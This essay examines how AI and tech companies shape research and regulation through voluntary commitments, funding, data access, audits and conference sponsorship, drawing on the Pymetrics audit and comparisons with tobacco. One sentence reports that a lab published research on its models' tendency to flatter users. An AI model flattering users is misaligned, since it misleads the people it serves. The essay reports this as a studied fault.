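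The researchers first asked people how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme by the companies and asked again. The programmes varied in how much recycled material companies would use in their containers (70% or 30%) and in how many companies took part (all or half). Relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry joined.

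Malhotra later gave figures from simulations that the team ran to see which side would prevail:

| Voluntary programme | Cases in which the pro-regulation side dominates |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Every company, deep | 4% |
| Every company, shallow | 16% |

He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". Some loss of support for a ban may be reasonable, because a ban has less left to achieve if companies use more recycled plastic. The worrying result is that a shallow programme caused most of the loss of support that a deep one did, presumably at much lower cost.

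These findings call for caution because asking people the same question before and after telling them about a voluntary programme draws attention to the programme. Outside an experiment, people would also hear from opponents who think it's too weak. The simulated percentages are less solid than the changes in opinion, since they depend on assumptions about how opinion turns into political victory. The programmes were also the companies' own, with no institute or outside researcher lending them credibility, so the experiments bear on whether voluntary action displaces rules but not on whether borrowed credibility does.

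AI companies have made broad and fairly shallow promises of this kind. In 2023 leading companies began signing voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the conduct of 16 signatories. They averaged 64% on public reporting. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies, but only two for sharing it with the government. The scores don't show whether the commitments made a law less likely. The study recommends that future commitments be clearer and open to public verification. Such commitments would give outside evaluators more to do and, if the critics are right, would also be a more persuasive substitute for a law.

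Evidence from an actual programme is more mixed. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, more than 1,200 firms pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny and that firms joined partly because they expected this. So voluntary action can weaken the enforcement of a rule even if the rule itself doesn't change. But Innes and Sam also found that pollution fell, so regulators got something in return for the lighter scrutiny. Firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with many environmentalists, which suggests that outside pressure helped produce the voluntary effort.

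Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad built a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists and hurts companies. Voluntary measures may therefore be a gain where no government was about to act, even though they are a loss where one was.

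No experiment seems to have told people about AI labs' safety commitments, or about the outsiders who work with the labs, and then measured support for binding rules. The nearest evidence comes from surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who trusted technology firms were not significantly less likely to agree that AI requires regulation, although one would expect them to be if trust in companies reduces the demand for rules.

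The result is weaker than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If trusting a lab makes people stop wanting rules because they think AI is less dangerous, this comparison would hide the effect. The question was also very general, and a person can agree that AI "requires regulation" while opposing every bill.

In another part of the study, people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, but putting the government in charge instead of the companies had only about a quarter of that effect. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between the government and the companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. This somewhat supports the critics, because many people want AI to be safe but care less about who makes it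 safe, so a voluntary scheme could satisfy them.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey study, found that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. Together with the experiments in which labels raised trust in AI, this is a reason to test experimentally whether labels weaken support for rules. The existing results don't establish that they do, because they come from different people answering different questions.

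Americans' support for AI rules hasn't collapsed since companies began voluntary efforts. In 2026, almost ten years after companies founded the Partnership on AI, 89% wanted independent review. That share might have been higher without voluntary efforts, but not by much. Such broad support probably doesn't decide whether a law passes. If borrowed credibility weakens AI rules, it more likely does so by persuading officials. They were only one of the three groups in the environmental experiments, and the AI surveys did not single them out.

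### Whether the loss outweighs the work

One reason to think the loss is larger is that a law applies to every company, including those that employ no safety researchers, and still applies after a sympathetic executive has left. A research team usually improves one company's models, for as long as the company lets it. However, a regulator can only require tests that somebody has invented, and inventing them is part of the research teams' work.

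Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let *h* be the harm that the work prevents directly, *H* the harm that a binding rule would prevent, and *d* the fall in the rule's probability that the work causes. Then

net effect = *h* − *dH*

and the work does net damage only if *d* is greater than *h*/*H*.

In an invented example, the work prevents 5 units of harm and the rule would prevent 40. The work breaks even if it lowers the rule's chances by 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points. If it lowers them from 50% to 40%, the public loses 4 units and gains 5, so the work is still worth doing. If it lowers them to 30%, the public loses 8 units and the critics are right. If the work makes the rule 5 points *more* likely, *d* is negative and the net gain is 5 + 2 = 7 units.

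The comparison between the harm a programme prevents directly and its effect on a rule has to use the same body of work on both sides. Taken at face value, the simulated figures for plastic packaging give a *d* of 52 points for a broad, shallow programme, and a net loss of almost 16 units, but that *d* is for a pledge by an entire industry. One university centre or one safety team would have a far smaller effect on a rule, and would also prevent far less harm directly.

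The formula rests on several assumptions, and changing them can move the answer a long way:

- **The two benefits simply add.** If a rule would prevent all the harm that the work prevents, the work is redundant whenever the rule passes. With a 50% chance of the rule to begin with, the break-even point drops from 12.5 to about 7 points. If instead the rule depends on the work, and would prevent only 20 units without the tests that researchers developed, the break-even point rises to 37.5 points.
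- **The rule either passes or fails.** A weaker rule is also a loss. If the rule has a 50% chance either way, and the work reduces what it would prevent from 40 units to 30, the expected loss is 5 units, which cancels the direct benefit entirely.
- **Timing doesn't matter.** In Egorov and Harstad's model self-regulation causes delay. A law that arrives two years late may still pass, so *d* is zero, yet the public has gone without it for two years.
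- **The work itself does no harm.** If safety research also makes a lab's models easier to sell, and the lab builds riskier ones sooner as a result, that harm has to come out of *h*.
- **The rule does more good than harm.** A badly written rule could have a small *H*, or a negative one, and heading it off would then be a benefit.

The size of *H* matters especially for people who worry about catastrophe. If the rule would prevent 1,000 units of harm and the work still prevents 5, the break-even point is a change of half a percentage point in the chance of a law. A larger change matters more than the work's direct effect, whether it raises or lowers that chance. Many safety researchers would reply that their work could prevent the catastrophe, which would make *h* very large too. Much of the dispute between them and their critics is about the ratio of *h* to *H*, which neither side can measure.

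### Whether it would happen anyway

Critics claim that a boycott by researchers would leave a lab more exposed to a law, which could stop it. People who work with labs often say that the lab would build its models with or without them, so it may as well have their help. This doesn't answer the critics, because their argument doesn't require the boycott itself to stop the lab.

The defence is much stronger in a country with no serious bill than in one whose legislature is drafting one, because a rule's probability can't fall by more than its starting value. If it started at 3%, then *d* can be at most 3 percentage points, and in the example above the work can't do net damage. Critics can answer that years of reassuring work are part of the reason nobody has written a bill. That may be true in some places, but it is much harder to establish than an effect on an existing bill.

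Another defence is that if one researcher refuses, someone else will take the job. But the replacement would legitimise the lab too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an equally good and equally respected person would step in, so that refusing would change nothing. Then the researcher who accepts is responsible for only a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the damage to the rule's chances. Because both shrink by the same proportion, work that was harmful on balance is still harmful, though less so.

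The answer changes when the replacement would differ from the person who refuses. A famous critic of the industry may be no better at finding flaws than an unknown colleague, but the critic's name gives the lab more legitimacy, so the critic has a strong reason to refuse. An unusually skilled researcher whom nobody outside the field has heard of has less reason to refuse, because they would add more direct benefit and little legitimacy. Replaceability is therefore a better excuse for an engineer than for an organisation like the ACLU, whose name was much of what it brought to the Partnership on AI.

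### What would count as evidence

A more serious objection is that no outcome could refute the accusation. If evaluators find no flaws in a model, critics can say that the evaluators vouched for the lab. If they find flaws and the lab fixes them, critics can say that the process made the lab look responsible. Critics can also say that the work prevented regulation if a legislature passes no rule, and that the industry wanted the rule if one passes.

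The complaint is partly right. A lab's standing may well rise in all these cases, so legitimation alone is too easy to find. Defenders can protect themselves the same way, by saying that any weak law is a first step and would have been weaker without them. But the claims that the work makes rules less likely, and that this does more harm than the work prevents, are about events that people can observe. Some observations would support the accusation and others would count against it:

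| Where to look | For the accusation | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' reasons | Lawmakers cite a lab's safety work when they drop or weaken a rule | Lawmakers cite researchers' findings when they propose or strengthen one |
| Bad findings | The lab keeps them private, or releases the model unchanged and on schedule | They become public, or the lab delays or changes the model |
| Enforcement | Regulators go easier on labs with respected partners, whose conduct is no better | Regulators treat these labs like the others, or the labs behave better |
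| What labs ask for | Labs present voluntary safety work as a reason not to legislate | Labs support laws that make the same work compulsory, with penalties |
| Departures | Pressure for rules grows after a respected partner leaves | Pressure stays the same, and faults take longer to come to light |
| Public opinion | Hearing that outside experts are involved reduces support for rules, even when they report problems | Support holds steady, or rises when they report problems |

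No single row would settle the matter, since an official may cite a lab's safety work to excuse a decision already made for other reasons, and a lab may support a law because its smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) addresses a similar problem with companies' ethics offices, some of which are only symbolic. The observations are most informative when both sides say beforehand what they expect to see. A critic who predicts that a lab will hide bad findings should become less confident if the lab publishes them and postpones a release.

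The public-opinion row would be the easiest to test. Researchers could tell one group of people that a lab is about to release a powerful model, a second group that a respected nonprofit had also tested the model and found no serious problems, and a third that the nonprofit had found a dangerous flaw. They would then ask everyone whether they supported a law requiring such tests. If support was lower in both groups that read about the nonprofit than in the first group, the nonprofit's involvement would be protecting the lab from regulation whatever it found. If support fell after the good report and rose after the bad one, the effect on rules would depend on how often evaluators find serious problems and whether they are free to publish them. Researchers could run the same experiment on legislators' staff.

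## How industry money and access shape research without dishonesty

How often outside experts find serious problems depends partly on which experts have money and data, and companies supply much of both. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that people may see a company's internal research as less legitimate than independent work. A company that supports academics can look more legitimate and still keep some control over what they study. Most of the examples come from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than today's AI models. None requires a dishonest researcher, because the influence works through ordinary decisions about what to publish, how to design a study and whom to fund.

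### Publishing, design and distraction

A company can shape the research record without lying by publishing only the studies that make it look good. Meta, which owns Facebook, has published research linking Facebook to longer life, support after a bereavement and higher voter turnout, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that every finding may be true. Facebook employees also reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. But hate speech had peaked during the protests of 2020 and was declining on all platforms, so it might have fallen anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed. They suspect that some measures did fail, which seems likely, but outsiders can't check.

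A company can avoid bad results by not collecting the data that might produce them, which is less clearly dishonest than hiding the results. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

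*Design bias* enters through the choices researchers make when setting up a study, and it can affect the result even if they report every step openly. One choice is how strong a result must be before it counts. Meta researchers who studied well-being accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. Meta and a group of academics were stricter when they studied Facebook's effect on the 2020 US election. They corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, because testing more outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The correction raised the chance figure for this result from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the team reported no significant effect, though the result would have counted under the 10% limit used for well-being.

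The election study's correction was good practice. A problem arises when a company's research as a whole applies a lower standard of evidence to benefits than to harms. Two studies are not enough to show that Meta's does.

The length of a study can also affect what it finds. In many experiments, researchers ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks and then measure how they feel. If a harm such as depression builds up over years, a short break may not undo it, and the experiment will find little effect. A company could prefer such experiments for a legitimate reason, since assigning people to groups at random is the standard way to establish cause.

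*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes a different technique, in which companies fund accurate and often very good research that still misleads people about something important. Coca-Cola has funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but people who hear mostly about asbestos may worry less about cigarettes. Technology companies have tended to direct attention towards their users. A Facebook study argued that users' own choices contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. The labels may well help, but a legislator who has read mainly about users' habits will probably think of labels before rules on how a platform ranks posts.

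### Industrial selection

A company can influence a field just by choosing which researchers to fund and then leaving them alone. Holman and Bruner called this *industrial selection* in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Using the history of medicine and a mathematical model, they argued that industry money can bias a whole research community without corrupting any of its members, as long as researchers use different methods and the field rewards those who do well.

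Suppose a companion chatbot slowly makes teenagers lonelier, and ten teams study whether it does. Five teams run three-week experiments, which detect the harm one time in five. The other five follow teenagers for two years and detect it four times in five. Each team publishes one study. The chatbot's maker then funds the teams that run short experiments, which lets each of them publish three. Later, former students of those teams start five more teams that run short experiments, also with company money.

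| Situation | Short studies | Long studies | Studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 5 | 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Company funds the short-study teams | 15 | 5 | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Their students start five more funded teams | 30 | 5 | 10 of 35 (29%) |

Every scientist in this example is honest. The short studies correctly find that three weeks with the chatbot makes little difference. The company never asked to see a draft, and its managers may sincerely believe that randomised experiments are better science. But a reader who counts studies will think the chatbot much safer in the last row than in the first, though it is equally harmful in both.

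The company can add to the effect by choosing which studies to pass on. In the second row, 13 of the 20 studies found no harm. If a lobbyist sends a legislator's staff only those 13, the evidence will look unanimous to them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this kind of selective sharing and finds that it can lead people to settle on a false belief. The paper adds that selective sharing and industrial selection strengthen each other, because funding produces more favourable results to share. A careful reviewer who separated the short studies from the long ones would notice the pattern, so selection works best on people who don't have time to do that, often including officials.

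In one example from medicine, drug companies backed heart researchers whose methods tended to make drugs against irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. These researchers mostly measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat. A large trial later found that patients on some of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. An essay in Zócalo Public Square says that thousands of people died, and that the researchers did the work they would have done anyway, only more of it.

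Holman and Bruner warn that money from independent sources can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the example, suppose that after the company has begun funding the short-study teams, a public agency pays for ten more studies and gives the money to the teams with the most publications. Those teams will run short studies, and the share of studies that find harm will fall from 35% to 30%. If the agency funds ten long studies instead, the share will return to 50%. A foundation could also create the same kind of bias by funding only researchers who share its view of which AI risks matter.

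### Access to data and computing power

Companies also influence research by deciding who sees their data. In the mid-2010s most social media companies let academics download large amounts of it, but they have since withdrawn most of that access. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even the ordinary terms of access can bias a study. Companies typically require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes many of the worst posts from the data, so studies that count harmful posts will undercount them.

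Bak-Coleman and colleagues call joint research *performative collaboration* when a company undertakes it mainly to serve its own practical goals, such as good publicity, rather than to produce good research. Their main example is the project on the 2020 election. Its two academic leaders already had ties to Meta. They could choose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

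The team published its plans in advance to show that it would not quietly drop unwelcome results. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, so the academics were studying a platform with less of it than usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. Meta may have had an excellent reason to act against harmful content around an election, but publishing a plan can't stop the company that runs a platform from changing it during a study.

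In another project, Meta agreed to give four research groups data on teenagers through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. The groups may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. If such posts cause harm, the groups could use sound methods and still miss it.

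But academics who refuse these terms may get no data at all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose a complete separation of industry and universities, because collaboration provides data that researchers couldn't otherwise get and helps academic ideas reach products. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's role in language technology research, cites earlier work in which academics with industry funding published more and could study more novel topics.

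In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Universities that want to do the same kind of research therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Her examples from AI, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, include company-sponsored doctoral programmes, company offices on campus and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation on fairness in AI.

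Dependence can have the same effect as industrial selection even if no company punishes anyone or chooses whom to fund. A professor who can't afford to train a large model will study something else, or study large models only in the ways their owners allow. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, as the gap in resources between companies and universities grew. This fits Whittaker's account, although the two trends could coincide for other reasons, such as companies hiring the academics who did such work.

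The argument is weaker for research that needs little computing power. Ochigame and colleagues could object that arrest records are a poor measure of crime without using any company's servers. Anyone can also download and examine models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces. But only the company that runs a commercial chatbot has records of how millions of people use it. Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities can't compete with companies in building the most advanced systems. They want universities to concentrate on judging and checking research, which will be hard if companies also control access to the material that needs checking.

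### How common industry ties are

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how much of the leading research is independent. They collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from Science, Nature, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) and four related journals. They searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. An article had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had worked for one of these companies, received its money or collaborated with its employees within the period the journal's rules cover. That period is three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science.

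| What they counted | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| Articles that show a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Articles with a tie in public records | 49% |
| Articles that declare no competing interests | 42% |
| Individual authors | 21% |
| Academic editors who handled the articles | 34% |
| Articles with a tie among authors, editors or reviewers (estimate) | 80% |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the most solid result, and it reflects badly on disclosure in the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that most researchers who don't disclose a tie probably just think it's irrelevant.

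The 80% is much less certain. Most reviewers are anonymous, so the team relied on 82 who had agreed to be named and who may differ from the rest. About 30% of the 82 had ties. If every article has two reviewers and each has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The share of articles with a tie rises with the number of people counted for each article, which is partly why 49% of articles had a tie when only 21% of authors did.

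A tie doesn't prove bias. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee is counted as having a tie for the next few years, even when writing about YouTube. The team did not test whether articles with ties reached conclusions that favoured companies. Companies may also seek out researchers who are already prominent rather than make them prominent. But the study probably undercounts ties, because public records miss many of them. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them appeared in the public data.

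The pattern of ties is more informative than the total. The top 10% of authors received 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this, but so would companies simply backing the most successful people. The team also sorted the articles into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is what distraction would look like. In the other three topics, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the field overall. (Two of the researchers work at a university centre that has taken money from Microsoft, as they disclose.)

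*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 AI papers that ten leading conferences published from 2018 to 2022. It counted only the funding that papers acknowledge, which is a stricter test than counting any tie to a company. About 10% acknowledged company money, and 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit money. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and may not mention free access to models or computing power.

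Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. These medians are a fairer comparison than the result likely to be quoted most, that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Those percentages exaggerate the difference. Each is the group's h5-index, the largest number *n* such that *n* of its papers have at least *n* citations, divided by the number of papers in the group. Larger groups usually have a higher *n*, so their papers need more citations to count. A paper with public or nonprofit funding needed 893, while a company-funded paper needed 570. Part of the reason company-funded papers are cited more is innocent. For example, Meta's paper on PyTorch, a programming library, has many citations because many researchers use PyTorch.

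Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues also report that company-funded papers cite one another more than other papers cite them. The effect is small, however, and it is stronger both among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones.

### Which AI dangers researchers study

Industrial selection and distraction should affect what researchers study more than whether their results are correct. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The sample had 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

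Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes problems that arise once people are using a product, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI mentioned any of them. The universities did little better, at 6%. Their counts, which divide each paper among its authors' institutions, allow a comparison by topic:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
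|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Errors are the topic that companies studied more intensively than universities did, though the numbers are small. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so this research improves the product as well as public safety. Misinformation mostly harms people who are not customers, and companies studied it a third as often. This pattern is expected if commercial usefulness guides honest researchers' choice of topics.

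The universities' 6% is harder to blame on companies. Academics may avoid these subjects because only companies hold the usage records, which would support Whittaker's argument. They may also follow the companies' lead to gain recognition, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. But some of the missing work may be in medical or legal journals, or use words that the search did not cover. Most papers about generative AI have nothing to do with harm, so a low percentage does not by itself show neglect.

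Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes extinction risk. Critics should distinguish between these causes. A researcher who believes that a future model could kill everyone has a reason to study alignment whoever pays, and funding from a lab may only help that researcher do more of it. This would still be industrial selection, but the lab would not have talked anyone out of studying medical errors.

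### The comparison with tobacco and drug companies

Medical research has a benchmark for how much sponsored and independent findings differ, which AI research lacks. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

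The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets the real treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists where sponsors can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the design and the "spin" in the conclusions. Some of the difference in findings may be legitimate, since a company will prefer to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. The review is still good evidence against the common reply that peer review will catch any bias, because the usual checks did not explain the difference.

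Many drug trials address the same question, so reviewers can compare the results by funder. In AI research, researchers have counted industry ties, topics and citations, but nobody seems to have tested whether company-funded researchers judge the same model to be safer than independent researchers do.

Tobacco is the harsher comparison. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts how cigarette companies responded to evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the council's money went to subjects other than the health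 effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they favoured projects that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 cigarette trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

That list is a very clear case of legitimation. The grants were real, and the recipients' names helped the defence whatever the research had found. Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar use of research when Google boasts of publishing more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Google itself evidently thinks funding matters, at least when it comes from a rival. They note that it once dismissed a critic's research because the software company Oracle had funded it.

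"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Its own figures fit general dependence on industry money better than a campaign to buy ethicists. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share was also 58% for all AI researchers at these universities, and 52% for all computer scientists.

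Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the analogy with tobacco is "both polarizing and imperfect", and that they chose it partly because readers already disapprove of tobacco money. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage an algorithm does is harder to trace than a death from cancer. Researchers also often need a company's permission to study its AI product, whereas they could study smokers without asking a cigarette company. The strongest evidence about tobacco came from internal documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. Without such documents about technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the influence is deliberate.

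Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while AI labs publicise some of the dangers of theirs. This difference matters more for AI labs than for the wider technology industry. Anthropic has reported that people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, developing malware and running networks of fake accounts in political influence campaigns. It has also published research on its models' tendency to flatter users.

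Labs are more open about some dangers than others. Strauss and colleagues observe that AI companies focus their disclosures on malicious use, where the user is at fault, and say little about harm from ordinary commercial use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that asbestos and oil companies kept quiet when they found a harm they could not remedy without losing their profits. A lab can block a fraudster and keep its other customers, but it has more to lose from research showing that people grow dependent on a chatbot they pay for every month. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either the companies or the universities on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

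## University institutes and conferences

Universities affect how people see AI companies in ways besides publishing research. Academics audit companies' products, academic conferences decide which of those audits to publish, and universities buy the products for teaching, usually with a promise of responsible use. An audit or a campus-wide licence can do good, but it can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

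### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants using short online games that were supposed to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. An employer's best staff in the same job had played the same games, and a statistical model scored applicants by how closely they resembled those staff. Employers typically rejected anyone the model didn't recommend. Pymetrics said it removed bias from every model before an employer used it.

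The company measured bias by the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US employment regulators. The regulators may investigate a hiring procedure if it selects one group less than 80% as often as the group it selects most. For example, a model that recommends 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants fails because the ratio is 0.7.

In March 2020 Pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to check its claim. The contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, set a price of $104,465 for the team to find out whether every model ready for use met the four-fifths rule, and whether Pymetrics held back the models that didn't.

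*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) lists what the researchers agreed to leave out of their audit of Pymetrics. They would not question the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness or the company's choice of racial and gender groups, or look at combinations of groups, such as Black men. They also did not examine whether the company's games predicted job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise. Wilson repeated this last limit to HR Brew (2022) while saying that Pymetrics had passed overall.

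The team read the source code and confirmed that the models did not use race or gender to score applicants. It then tried to make the software produce a biased model by feeding it manipulated data about an employer's staff. Each time, the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that could pass the bias test. But the team found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the test and releasing a model. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team considered reasonable.

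Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics passed, subject to the limits they listed. In March 2021 they presented the work at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic conference on the ethics of AI. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. She was listed last, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior author.

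### The auditors' defence

Wilson and colleagues called their work a "cooperative audit". An outsider can study a hiring tool by sending it invented applicants, but can't read its code or watch the company's staff build a model. Pymetrics let the researchers do both. It is unlikely to have done so without promises to protect its trade secrets, so the researchers needed some cooperation to get this access.

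The Northeastern researchers also defended taking pymetrics' money. They argued that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few researchers could afford to become auditors, and graduate students would work for nothing. They took the payment as a grant to the university, kept their tests secret from the company and reserved the right to publish unfavorable results. According to their paper, company employees contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not write or change the audit's methods or results. The researchers wrote a separate report without company authors, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Wilson posted it with the contract and budget on a page called *Algorithm Audits*.

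The contract supports most of this defence. Pymetrics could ask the team to remove confidential information, but it could not edit the findings or stop their publication. It had 30 days to respond to any bad findings and could require the report to describe its efforts to fix them. This seems fair, since applicants gain when a company fixes a flaw quickly, though it also means the report would have paired any bad findings with something favourable to the company.

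Wilson and colleagues, who audited Pymetrics, say that they received all the money before they delivered their findings, so that the company could not make payment depend on a good result. The contract didn't guarantee this order. The last third of the money was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60, so the report could have come first. But nothing in the contract made payment depend on the result.

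### The critics' case

A year later, FAccT published *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), which criticized both the audit and the conference. Young, Katell and Krafft argued that the company's funding, its influence over the scope and the four co-authors from the company all cast doubt on the audit's independence. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the audit paper if the results had contradicted the company. They did not claim that the findings were false, and they acknowledged that the auditors had been open about the arrangement.

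Their suspicion about unfavourable results is hard to test on a single case. The contract protected the team's right to publish bad news, and the separate report shows that the team could do so without the company's help. But a company that expects to fail is unlikely to invite auditors. So even if every auditor is honest, the voluntary audits that people hear about will be more favourable than audits of a random sample of products would be.

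Young and colleagues also objected that Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited", although the auditors had distinguished their cooperative audit from an external one. The auditors share the blame, since their report also calls the audit "independent".

Young and colleagues say that Pymetrics used the audit paper's acceptance at FAccT in its advertising, but the company web page they cite is dated May 2020, when the audit was still under way. The contract already allowed Pymetrics to use the university's name in a press release about the project's "existence and purpose". The company could therefore gain credibility from hiring the auditors before anyone knew what they would find. A better contract would have let Pymetrics mention the audit only after the results were public, and only with a link to them.

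Young and colleagues object more broadly that FAccT presents company-funded papers alongside critical ones, so critics who write and review for the conference end up endorsing work they oppose. Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind were among its sponsors in 2021, as were several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies, and Wilson sat on its executive committee when it accepted the Pymetrics paper. Reviewers did not see authors' names, which protects unknown authors from prejudice but in this case probably also hid that Pymetrics' chief executive was an author. The conference did not yet require authors to disclose their funding in full at the review stage.

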